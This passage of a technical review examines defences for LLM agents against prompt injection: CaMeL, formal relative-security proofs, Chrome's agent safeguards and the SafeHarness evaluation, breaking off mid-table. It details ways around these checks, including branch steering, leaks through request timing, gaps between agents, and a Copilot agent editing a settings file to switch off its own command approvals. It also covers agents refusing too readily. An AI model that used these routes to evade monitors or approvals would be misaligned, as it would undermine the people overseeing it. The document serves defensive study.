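5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs the email tool's policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes. The program stays the same, because the privileged model wrote it before anything opened the notes. But the quarantined model would extract the attacker's address, and with the Dual LLM pattern alone, the program would send the document there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, which Willison says was new to him. In CaMeL, the address has the same tags as the notes when it reaches the email tool. A policy can allow the email only if the recipient is already on a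 trusted list, and otherwise ask the user.

The interpreter can't determine from the tags whether an address is correct. Bob's real address would carry the same tags, so unless it is on the trusted list, the user has to approve the email even when nobody has tampered with the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, has a similar example in which an injection cannot change the subject or body that the planner wrote, but the recipient stays marked as untrusted even when the message goes to the right person.

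The policy also has to check the right arguments. If it checks only the recipient, an attacker could keep Bob's address but change the document name, and Bob would receive a file the user never meant to send. A rule based on who may read each file would catch this only if Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

### What the guarantee depends on

Developers can put a text filter in front of almost any agent, but CaMeL replaces the agent loop, because the privileged model has to finish its program before the first tool result arrives. The program has to parse results the model has never seen, so each tool's description must specify the format it returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these formats to every tool description in two benchmarks to get reasonable results, and report that the original CaMeL evaluation needed the same addition. Adding the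 formats is a modest, one-time task for a fixed set of tools.

The policies also need tools with a clear meaning. A policy can check the recipient and body of a "send email" call. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen has tools like "click at this position", which could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site depending on what is there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and leaves out the policies for this reason.

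Planning ahead was also much harder for computer-use agents. The planner could not see the screen, so it had to write a branch for each possible situation, such as a cookie banner or a browser that was already open. CaMeL programs had an average of 3.7 branches on AgentDojo and 39.7 for computer use, where about half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that never ran. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks.

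The separation between the two models can also fail when the orchestration changes. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents, with one, the orchestrator, calling the others as tools. Each agent kept untrusted data away from its own privileged model. But when the orchestrator put a tool result into its instructions to another agent, that agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the untrusted text, and an injection could add a new action to its program. They prove that any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool has this weakness if agents can include tool results in the instructions they pass on.

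The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the written instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part depends on a tool result. The other carries data along with its tags, and the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the data but not read it. The fix works only if every agent's interpreter enforces it.

Unlike an ordinary loop, CaMeL also gives developers a complete plan they can inspect before it runs. CaMeL's own policies look at one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, which searches all possible paths, to look for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the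 plan. Ray showed that a gate on single actions cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Checking the whole plan partly gets around this limit, although a tool can still fail after the check.

### Results and costs

In CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with GPT-4o, 0% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53.6% of tasks without an attack and 54.5% under attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote these figures in *Indirect Prompt Injections* because they could not fully reproduce them. In their own run, GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% under attack, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL therefore seems to have reduced task completion by around 30 percentage points without an attack, and not at all under attack. The comparison is rough because it combines results from two teams and the 53.6% has a margin of about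 10 points either way.

A later re-run was less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The re-run used CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which could account for some of CaMeL's shortfall.

CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates work to four specialised agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. This makes sense because CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program without seeing any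 data, which mostly tests planning and coding.

The same study also ran 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. With CaMeL on each agent, every successful attack exploited the gap between agents. That gap completely breaks the guarantee, but it led to only about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, so a developer who looked only at the success rate could easily have missed it.

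GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot show any security benefit from adding CaMeL to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, citing large-scale tests in which attackers adapted their attacks to each model and had some success against every frontier model.

CaMeL also takes more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured a median of 3,643 input tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 2,004 for an undefended agent, and 585 output tokens compared with 271. These figures give ratios of about 1.8 and 2.2, although their text reports 2.82 and 2.73. The average input counts are further apart, at 13,463 compared with 3,764, which suggests that a minority of tasks use far more tokens than the rest. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it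 after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

A simple filter can score better on these measures. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a sanitizer, an LLM that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions. With GPT-4o, it also had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo and completed 74% of tasks. But some attacks got past it when they had another model refine them over ten rounds using feedback from the defence. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%. CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack to protect the plan, so rewording an injection cannot add a tool call to a program that already exists.

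### Harms that CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that someone could trick a user into pasting in a malicious prompt, which the privileged model would then treat as trusted. They also note that CaMeL doesn't check its final output to the user. If a document contains a planted request to forward a file to an outside address, a summary may repeat the request, and the user may carry it out.

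Untrusted data can also affect which part of the plan runs. If a program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, whoever wrote the invoice can influence whether it gets paid. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their computer-use agents, deceptive page content could make the quarantined model give a wrong report and send the agent down a harmful branch that the planner had written for another purpose. They tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and checking with a second model, but also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both.

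Information can leak without appearing in any argument. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Errors and timing can reveal secrets similarly.

Keeping untrusted content away from planning also limits which tasks an agent can do. An agent that must plan before it reads cannot handle "do whatever the to-do list in this email says", because the actions are in the untrusted text. CaMeL is one of several designs with this limit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes another paper's description of such patterns for agents, which "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The CaMeL paper also acknowledges the burden of writing and maintaining policies, and the problem of approval fatigue. Willison, who has worked on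 application security for two decades, is nervous about any scheme that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Machine-checked verdicts

A benchmark, like Anderson's tiger teams, cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. Two papers from November 2026 try to rule out such attacks with proofs about small mathematical models of agents. The first, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), starts from the difficulty of defining a leak. Under the strictest classical definition, nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would fail that test, even though it is doing what the user wants.

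Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan, under the same runtime monitor (the component that allows or denies each call), but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Take two runs of the real agent, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user has different secrets. They form a leak if the attacker supplied the same content in both but saw something different:

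Leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) if Input(*r*₁) = Input(*r*₂) and Seen(*r*₁) ≠ Seen(*r*₂).

The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair, the reference also has two runs with the same secrets that form a leak, though the attacker may send the reference different content. For example, an injection that makes the calendar assistant send the user's calendar is not a new leak if a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. An injection that makes the assistant also send a password-reset code is a new leak, because no email would make the reference send one.

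This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a secret and tells them whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret would still count as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules out this case by not letting the reference's input depend on the secrets.

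The main positive result concerns a "fence", a rule that takes tools away from the agent. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection could call. The proof covers every model whose injected instructions are single tool calls and which follows them on a schedule fixed in advance, but not a model in which the timing depends on a secret.

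The timing of a restriction matters. If a plan reads an email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up the ability to send messages, the model can follow instructions in the email and send the secret before the restriction takes effect. Moving the restriction between the email and the secret protects the secret, but the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, which an injection can make it send before the restriction takes effect. To prevent both leaks, the restriction must be in place by the time the email arrives. Dongol contrasts this with attacks on processors, where the leaking code already exists and a barrier can go just before it. An injection adds its own leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injection.

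Memory can make the agent vulnerable again. If the monitor restores the agent's tools for the next task while the old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email. Clearing the context first prevents this, but only if the agent carries nothing over from before. Dongol notes that this assumption fails when a harness retrieves memory from earlier sessions.

The second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), adds a test for unwanted actions. An agent passes if every sequence of actions an attacker can cause is one the attacker could also have caused with the reference. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice. The agent still passes if an injection can change the payee, because the attacker could have written that payee on the invoice. It fails if an injection can add a second payment, because the reference pays only once.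 A third test, relative robustness, also requires the same reference runs to reproduce both a leak and the actions that came with it.

The table gives the second paper's verdicts on several designs.

| Design | Adds no leaks | Adds no actions | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor revokes tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan gives up tools before the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
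| Plan gives up tools after reading the email | No | No | No |
| Monitor returns tools while the old email is in context | No | No | No |
| Monitor returns tools only in a fresh session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow-list of arguments | Yes | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | No | No | No |
| User approves the use of a tool | No | No | No |
| User approves one exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
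| Quarantined model without tags | No | Yes | No |
| Quarantined model with CaMeL-style tags | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these verdicts come from one small example of each design, often tested with one attack, so a "yes" doesn't necessarily apply to every product that uses the mechanism. A "no" is more informative because it identifies a concrete failure that developers can test for. The verdict on exact approval supports Lambert's decision to issue a token for one specific call, because if the user approves only the tool, an injected call can use up the approval first. But the first paper shows that exact approval can still leak a little information to an attacker who can time the messages.

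CaMeL-style tags pass the example because the monitor refuses every reply that depends on private data, including the honest one. Private data can still leak if the attacker can see the refused requests. In another example, the plan uses the quarantined model's answer to decide whether to send a 1 or a 0. The tags allow both messages because neither contains private data, but the choice between them reveals some. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this channel by also tagging values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol has not yet modelled that mode, so CaMeL as a whole still has no machine-checked proof of this kind.

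An agent can pass the tests without being useful. In a model of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the fence blocks both an injected payment and the bill payment the user wanted. A list of permitted payees would allow the bill payment, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

Dongol also applied the definitions to published attacks. In a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, the agent needed approval to run terminal commands but not to edit project files. One of those files contained the approval setting, so the agent could use its unrestricted file-writing tool to turn approvals off. Either a fence or a protected settings file would have fixed the flaw.

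Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorems in both papers. The theorems still depend on assumptions about the harness, including complete mediation and a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. The first paper excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Most agents in use work this way, including the one in Chrome.

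### Chrome's agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's security design for a Gemini agent that can click, type and move between websites for a user. The planning model reads the pages it visits, and Parker accepts that this makes it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and marks untrusted text, but expects some attacks to succeed anyway. Letting the planner read pages is an understandable choice for a general-purpose browser, given how much performance Foerster and colleagues lost by planning without seeing the screen.

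Chrome instead applies the separation to a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Parker says draws partly on CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern. After the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

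The critic is still an LLM judge, and the planner it checks has read the page. A malicious page could therefore lead the planner to propose an action that looks reasonable from its metadata, such as buying a similar but worse product. CaMeL's interpreter would record that the choice of product came from the page. Parker describes no equivalent tracking of individual values in Chrome.

Browsers already stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent that is logged in to many sites and can move between them could bypass that protection. For each task, Google therefore gives Chrome's agent one set of sites it may only read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function with no access to web content decides which sites are relevant. The browser can keep content from all other sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page, from reaching the model.

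Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Suppose a comment on the recipe page contains an instruction to open the user's email. The gating function should block this, because the task has nothing to do with email. If the instruction is instead to add an expensive extra item, the site limits don't help, because both sites are already permitted. The critic would have to detect the extra item, or the user would have to spot it before paying.

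Chrome launched with a simpler version of this design that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected real tasks. A separate check restricts model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker's server.

User confirmation covers three kinds of action. The agent must ask before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, which Chrome checks against a list. It must also ask before signing in with Google's password manager, and the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. For purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or let the user finish the step. This last check is weaker because Chrome must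 first recognise that an action is consequential, and Parker says Google is still improving the classifiers' accuracy.

Willison hoped that someone would combine CaMeL's approach with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Chrome provides defaults, so users don't have to write policies, and Google can enforce them because it controls the browser the agent acts through. But the gating function and the critic have to judge relevance for each task, and a wrong judgement can let an attack through. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and measures how often they succeed, but Parker's account doesn't report those rates or how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

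## SafeHarness: four linked checks inside the agent loop

Most agents need each tool result to choose the next call, so they can't fix a plan in advance as CaMeL does. SafeHarness, a research system from April 2026, keeps this loop and adds checks at every stage. It links the checks so that a detection at one stage can make the checks at another stricter.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to address three complaints about existing guardrails. A filter outside the harness has no information about which text led the model to propose a tool call. Separate checks do not share their findings, so flagging an input does not affect how strictly the next tool call is checked. Most guardrails can only allow or block, so once an attack gets through, the agent continues with a corrupted context and all its privileges.

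### The four layers

SafeHarness has four layers: Inform, Verify, Constrain and Correct. Inform cleans text before the model reads it, including the user's request, the conversation history and every tool result. It strips out hidden characters and comments, then searches for phrases typical of injections. If it finds any, an LLM rewrites the text to keep the facts and remove the commands. Inform also tags each piece of text with its source and a trust level. Text from users and other agents gets medium trust, tool results and retrieved documents get low trust, and anything flagged becomes untrusted.

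Lin and colleagues present the LLM rewrite as a defense against injections worded to avoid the phrase search. By default, however, the rewrite runs only on text the phrase search has flagged, so it would never receive those injections. An optional mode applies the rewrite to every input, which requires an extra model call each time.

Verify examines each proposed tool call in up to three stages. First, fixed rules give the call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and any file paths. In the published settings, a call that scores below 0.3 goes ahead and one that scores 0.7 or more is blocked. For scores in between, an LLM judge reads the call with some recent history and rates it safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the rating is uncertain, the judge then determines whether the call came from the user's intent or from an injection, and Verify allows or blocks it accordingly.

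This last question is about the cause of a call, not its likely consequences. If an agent mistakenly tries to delete the wrong folder, no injection is involved, so the final stage would presumably allow the deletion. The PocketOS deletion had no attacker either, so the rules or the judge's initial ruling would have had to stop it. The final stage's prompt also includes at most 1,000 characters of context, which is less than the complaint about outside filters might suggest.

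Constrain controls which tools the agent may use, sorting them into five risk tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, it issues a signed permission for each tool. Each permission expires after 600 seconds or 50 uses, so it is much broader than Lambert's approval of one exact call. SafeHarness starts each session with every tier available, whatever the task. This falls short of least privilege, because an agent that only needs to read files also receives tools for deleting them.

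Constrain also signs each tool's description when the developer registers the tool, and checks the signature before every call. This detects later tampering, but a description that was malicious from the start would have a valid signature. An altered description of one tool could also steer the model towards another tool whose signature is intact, because the model reads the descriptions before it calls anything.

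Constrain runs before Verify, which saves the cost of an LLM judgement on calls the agent has no permission to make.

Correct limits the damage when something has gone wrong. Every three steps, it saves a checkpoint of the agent's files, history length and memory. If Verify diagnoses an injection, Correct restores the latest checkpoint. Because the checkpoint includes memory, this also removes any false entry the agent has stored since then, but it can't recall an email already sent.

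After a rollback, Correct also raises a restriction level that starts at 0:

| Restriction level | Tools the agent can still use |
|---|---|
| 0 | All |
| 1 | All except destructive tools |
| 2 | Read-only, write and execute tools |
| 3 | Read-only and write tools |
| 4 | Read-only tools |

The level falls by one after five safe actions in a row. Lin and colleagues included this recovery so that a single detection would not severely limit the agent for the rest of the session.

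### One suspicious tool result

One of the paper's case studies shows how the links between the checks work. A user asks an agent to share a customer list with a marketing agency and check the list for sensitive data. When the agent opens the file, the tool result contains a planted instruction to email the list to a stranger.

1. Inform flags the result, removes the instruction and tags the text as untrusted. It also records a violation.
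2. Because of the tag, Verify cannot approve the next call on a low risk score alone. The LLM judge has to examine it as well.
3. Suppose the model still proposes the email. Constrain checks the tool's permission, tier and signature, and then Verify examines the call.
4. If the judge rules the call unsafe, Verify blocks it and Correct raises the restriction level as a precaution. If the judge is uncertain and then diagnoses an injection, Correct also restores the last checkpoint. If the fixed rules block the call by themselves, neither happens.
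5. Constrain applies the new level to later calls. Level 1 removes only destructive tools, so the agent can probably still send email until the level reaches 2.

In the published trace, the agent proposed the email, and the fixed rules blocked it with a score of 0.85. The agent then shared the list with the agency, as the user had asked. The trace doesn't explain how the agent got the stranger's address, which appeared only in the planted instruction that Inform had supposedly removed before the model read the result. Either some of the instruction got through or the abridged trace leaves something out.

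A separate monitor looks for patterns across calls. It counts violations, which include injections found by Inform, calls blocked by Constrain, unsafe verdicts from Verify and suspicious changes to memory. It then calculates a rate over a window of up to 20 recent actions:

violation rate = violations in the window / actions in the window.

When the rate exceeds 0.3, every later call has to go to the LLM judge. In a full window of 20 actions, this takes seven violations, because six give a rate of exactly 0.3. The monitor is much more sensitive at the start of a run, when the window contains fewer actions. One published trace has a rate of 0.33, which is impossible with 20 actions but would result from one violation in the first three.

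In the experiment, the single-agent harness stopped after at most five steps. The 20-action window probably never filled, so one or two violations would have been enough to trigger the stricter checks. The agent would also rarely have had enough steps left for the five safe actions needed to regain its tools. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the default settings would perform in a long session, where a single violation adds only 5 percentage points to the violation rate and the untrusted tag affects only the next call.

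Recovery could also be a weak point in long sessions. The published algorithm restores the agent's environment after an injection but doesn't clear the conversation, so the agent could regain its tools while suspicious text is still in the context. One of the designs that failed Dongol's tests allowed this. Inform's cleaning reduces the risk only when it detects the injection.

### The experiment

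Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes, Chat and Reasoner, the second of which works through a problem before answering. They ran both modes in three harnesses:

- **Single agent:** One model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- **Multi-agent:** A critic reviews the main agent's proposed actions, with up to two rounds of revision.
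- **Self-evolving:** A single agent also stores reusable skills in memory and refines them as it works.

The agents did each task once without an attack and once under each of five attacks. The first attack planted instructions in the task, the second planted them in a tool result, the third altered the tool descriptions, and the fourth added fabricated conversation history. The fifth combined the other four.

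The study compared SafeHarness with an unprotected agent and with three simpler guardrails. The first was a safety policy in the system prompt. The second filtered the agent's inputs and outputs but had no access to the harness. The third combined a phrase search with an LLM audit of the agent's reasoning, following the design of LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system. Lin and colleagues ordered the defenses by how deeply each is built into the agent, from the prompt to SafeHarness, and tested the effect of that depth.

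The table shows the unsafe behaviour rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent acted unsafely, excluding runs that produced no meaningful response. Each figure covers 1,200 runs.

| Harness and mode | No protection | Prompt | Outside filter | Pipeline checks | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Chat | 51.2% | 40.7% | 47.2% | 46.8% | 28.7% |
| Single agent, Reasoner | 57.3% | 43.1% | 52.8% | 51.3% | 34.6% |
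| Multi-agent, Chat | 45.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% | 39.7% | 26.3% |
| Multi-agent, Reasoner | 48.2% | 39.3% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| Self-evolving, Chat | 62.0% | 54.2% | 59.3% | 56.7% | 39.2% |
| Self-evolving, Reasoner | 61.8% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in all six settings. On average, it reduced that rate by about 38% compared with no protection. Lin and colleagues repeat this figure in the version published in *Frontiers of Computer Science*. But in its best result, about a quarter of the counted runs were still unsafe.

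### Why a prompt beat two deeper guardrails

The prompt beat both the outside filter and the pipeline checks in every setting, even though it was the least integrated of the guardrails, so depth of integration doesn't explain the ranking. A better explanation is that much of the unsafe behaviour was unrelated to attacks.

Around 63% of the tasks in the full benchmark are requests the agent should refuse. Without an attack, the unprotected single agent in Chat mode was unsafe in 47.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% across all conditions. A filter that looks for injections has little to detect in such runs. Over the 200 runs without an attack, the outside filter blocked one action and the pipeline checks blocked six. SafeHarness blocked 174, presumably because its rules and path restrictions apply to a dangerous command whatever prompted it. A prompt can also discourage dangerous actions without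 recognising an attack, and it reduced the unsafe rate to 39.1%, compared with 31.8% for SafeHarness.

The filters did better when the attacker planted instructions directly in the task, an attack they were suited to stop. In Chat mode, the single agent was unsafe in 32.5% of runs with the outside filter, 30.2% with the pipeline checks and 32.8% with the prompt. SafeHarness again had the lowest rate, at 22.0%.

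The reported attack success rates don't separate these two kinds of harm. They fit a simple formula:

attack success rate = unsafe behaviour rate × completion rate.

For example, when the attacker planted instructions in the task, the unprotected single agent had an unsafe rate of 47.03% and a completion rate of 92.5%. Multiplying these gives 43.5%, the attack success rate reported in the paper. The measure therefore counts every unsafe run under attack as a success for the attacker, even if the agent ignored the injection and did something else unsafe. When the attacker planted instructions in tool results, the unsafe rate was 44.6%, slightly lower than the 47.7% without an attack, yet the paper reports an attack success rate of 43.5%. These attack success rates are not comparable with AgentDojo's, which measure how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

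### Multi-agent and memory results

SafeHarness had the lowest unsafe rates in the multi-agent harness, but it also reduced task completion. In Chat mode, completion fell from 86.5% without protection to 77.9% with SafeHarness, whereas the prompt raised it to 91.8%. Even with no attack, SafeHarness reduced completion from 81.5% to 69.5%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in the completion rate to blocked unsafe completions, noting that the share of attacked runs that were both completed and safe rose from 48.1% to 59.4%. However, their scoring counts a sensible refusal as a completed, safe run, so an agent that refused an unsafe request after a block would not have lowered the completion rate. It seems more likely that blocks and critic reviews used up the available rounds and left some runs with no useful result.

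The prompt did better on the combined measure, with 62.3% of attacked runs both completed and safe, compared with 59.4% for SafeHarness. In Reasoner mode, the figures were 55.2% and 54.4%. A developer with a similar multi-agent harness would therefore have gained little or no benefit from using SafeHarness instead of a paragraph of instructions, unless avoiding unsafe actions mattered much more than finishing tasks. SafeHarness clearly beat the prompt on this measure in the other two harnesses. For the single agent in Chat mode, it scored 67.5% and the prompt 55.7%.

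Completion rates can also overstate utility in all three harnesses. A refusal can count as a meaningful response, so an agent that refuses too readily may still have a high completion rate. The paper doesn't report completion separately for tasks the agent could have finished safely, so it is hard to know how many of the blocked actions were legitimate.

The self-evolving agent was the least safe without protection. Lin and colleagues suggest that its persistent memory and changing skills give attackers more to exploit. SafeHarness reduced its overall unsafe rate by more than 20 points in both modes, but performed much worse against fabricated history, where the rate fell only from 71.8% to 56.0% in Chat mode and from 74.7% to 56.5% in Reasoner mode. The prompt didn't help against fabricated history in Chat mode, where it left the unsafe rate at 77.3%.

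Checkpoints may be a poor remedy for this attack, because the false history is in place before the agent's first step and restoring a checkpoint would not necessarily remove it. Han (2026) found in *Weighing the Envelope* that false approvals in memory were also hard to counter with warnings on tools.

### Are four layers necessary and sufficient?

Lin and colleagues claim that their four layers are both necessary and sufficient to cover the agent's life cycle. They argue that the layers are sufficient because an agent's work has four phases (input, decision, execution and state update) and one layer guards each phase. This shows that every phase has a check, but not that the check catches the hazards in that phase. More than a quarter of runs were still unsafe, so the layers are not sufficient to make an agent safe.

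Even the coverage of the phases has gaps. In the paper's threat table, the main defense against memory corruption is the protected memory store, which is outside the four layers. The published algorithm also returns the agent's final answer to the user without checking it, so the answer could disclose private data or repeat a planted request. Tallam and Miller warned of the same problem in CaMeL.

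The paper gives a reason why each layer is necessary. For example, Constrain is necessary because Verify may make mistakes, and Correct is necessary because every other layer may fail. These are sensible arguments for having backups, but they don't show how much each layer contributes. That would take an ablation, which removes one part at a time and measures the change.

The April 2026 paper, including its appendices, has no ablation of the layers or the links between them. Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the links were "especially valuable against composite attacks". The results are consistent with this conclusion. Under the combined attack, the single agent in Chat mode was unsafe in 24.2% of runs with SafeHarness, compared with 47.6% with the outside filter and 52.1% with the pipeline checks.

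But SafeHarness also has signatures, permissions and path restrictions that the other guardrails lack. The combined attack alters the descriptions of the tools for reading files, running commands and sending email, so the signature check could have stopped many unsafe calls even if the checks had not been linked. In the multi-agent harness, the outside filter, which has no links, reduced the Chat rate under the combined attack from 41.1% to 27.9%, while SafeHarness reduced it to 23.2%. Later research has used SafeHarness as a baseline, but comparisons with the whole system don't isolate the effect of the links either.

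A developer could test the links fairly easily by running the same four layers with the links switched off, so that a flagged tool result no longer affects Verify and an unsafe verdict no longer affects Constrain. Any difference in unsafe behaviour would then come from the links.

### Limits of the test

GPT-4o-mini both judged tool calls inside SafeHarness and graded the finished runs. If it misclassifies an unsafe action as safe, SafeHarness may allow the action and the evaluation may score it as safe. The grades also tend to agree with SafeHarness's blocks, because the same model produces both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may share blind spots, and they used rule-based checks for comparison. Their version of LlamaFirewall used the same underlying components as SafeHarness, so a shared judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two systems.

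That version was a reimplementation of LlamaFirewall's main pattern. This makes the comparison more controlled, but the result may not apply to the released LlamaFirewall.

The tools were simulated and returned fixed outputs. This is reasonable for testing dangerous commands, but it makes recovery look easier than it would be in practice. A simulated file system is simple to restore, whereas a real agent may have changed a customer's account or triggered a payment by the time Correct intervenes.

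Finally, the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Each attack used fixed texts, with eight variants for instructions in the task and five for instructions in tool results. An attacker who knew that Inform searches for particular phrases would avoid them, and some adapted attacks got past Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer. Nobody has reported a comparable test of SafeHarness's filter, and Lin and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open problem.

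### Evidence that architecture matters little

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six models and found that the scaffold (the arrangement of model calls around a question) explained 0.5% of the variance in safety, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. This result seems to contradict the idea that safety depends on how an agent is built.

Gringras compared asking the model questions directly with asking them through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and another added a critic. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate model call and combined the answers. The overall share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with the tool loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

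Much of the map-reduce decline came from splitting the test questions. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options from the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of the safety they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, regained none.

The 0.5% figure is compatible with SafeHarness's results partly because the share of variance explained can be tiny even when a change matters in practice. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance comes from differences between individual questions. If *k* scaffolds have equal numbers of answers and safe rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, with mean *p*, the share of variance explained by the scaffold is:

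share = [(*p*₁ − *p*)² + … + (*p*ₖ − *p*)²] / [*k* × *p*(1 − *p*)].

The formula gives about 0.4% of variance explained for Gringras's four rates, close to the reported figure, even though the rate for map-reduce fell by 7.3 points. It gives about 2.5% for the five security conditions in SafeHarness's single-agent Chat test, where the unsafe rate ranged from 28.7% to 51.2%. Most developers would probably care about a difference that large, even though it explains little of the variance.

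The share for benchmarks is larger mainly because the tests vary widely in difficulty. When asked directly, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of questions about social bias but only 33.8% of questions that tested whether they would agree with a user's opinion to please them.

The two studies also changed different things. Gringras varied how model calls were arranged, while Lin and colleagues added controls over what an agent could do. The only tools in Gringras's study were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question itself, none of which could cause harm. The output was an answer to a multiple-choice question, so a permission system or a rollback would have had nothing to block or undo. Gringras cautions that the near-zero result for the tool loop may not apply to agents that retrieve outside information.

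Averaging across models also hides large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold. That conclusion is much closer to the case for joint design than the 0.5% figure suggests.

The wording of a check can also matter more than the number of model calls. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras ran three versions of a four-call review that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, all six models' accuracy on the bias test stayed within 4 points of its level without review. With forceful instructions to look for bias, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 22.0 points, often because models said they could not tell, even though the passage contained the answer. This could be another reason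 a well-worded prompt can compete with a more elaborate guardrail.

Studies of agents with working tools differ on how much the harness affects security. Han cites a 9,720-case experiment on poisoned tools in which nine agent frameworks had similar results and differences in resistance came mostly from the model. None of those frameworks was designed to defend against the attack, so the experiment could not measure what such a defence would add. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which ran 328 cases on seven harnesses, found that changing either the harness or the model substantially changed how well an agent contained threats that persist in its files or memory.

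*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer difference between harnesses. The study gave agents ordinary tasks with malicious instructions planted in material such as configuration files, extensions and stored memory. The table shows attack success rates for two models in three open-source harnesses.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
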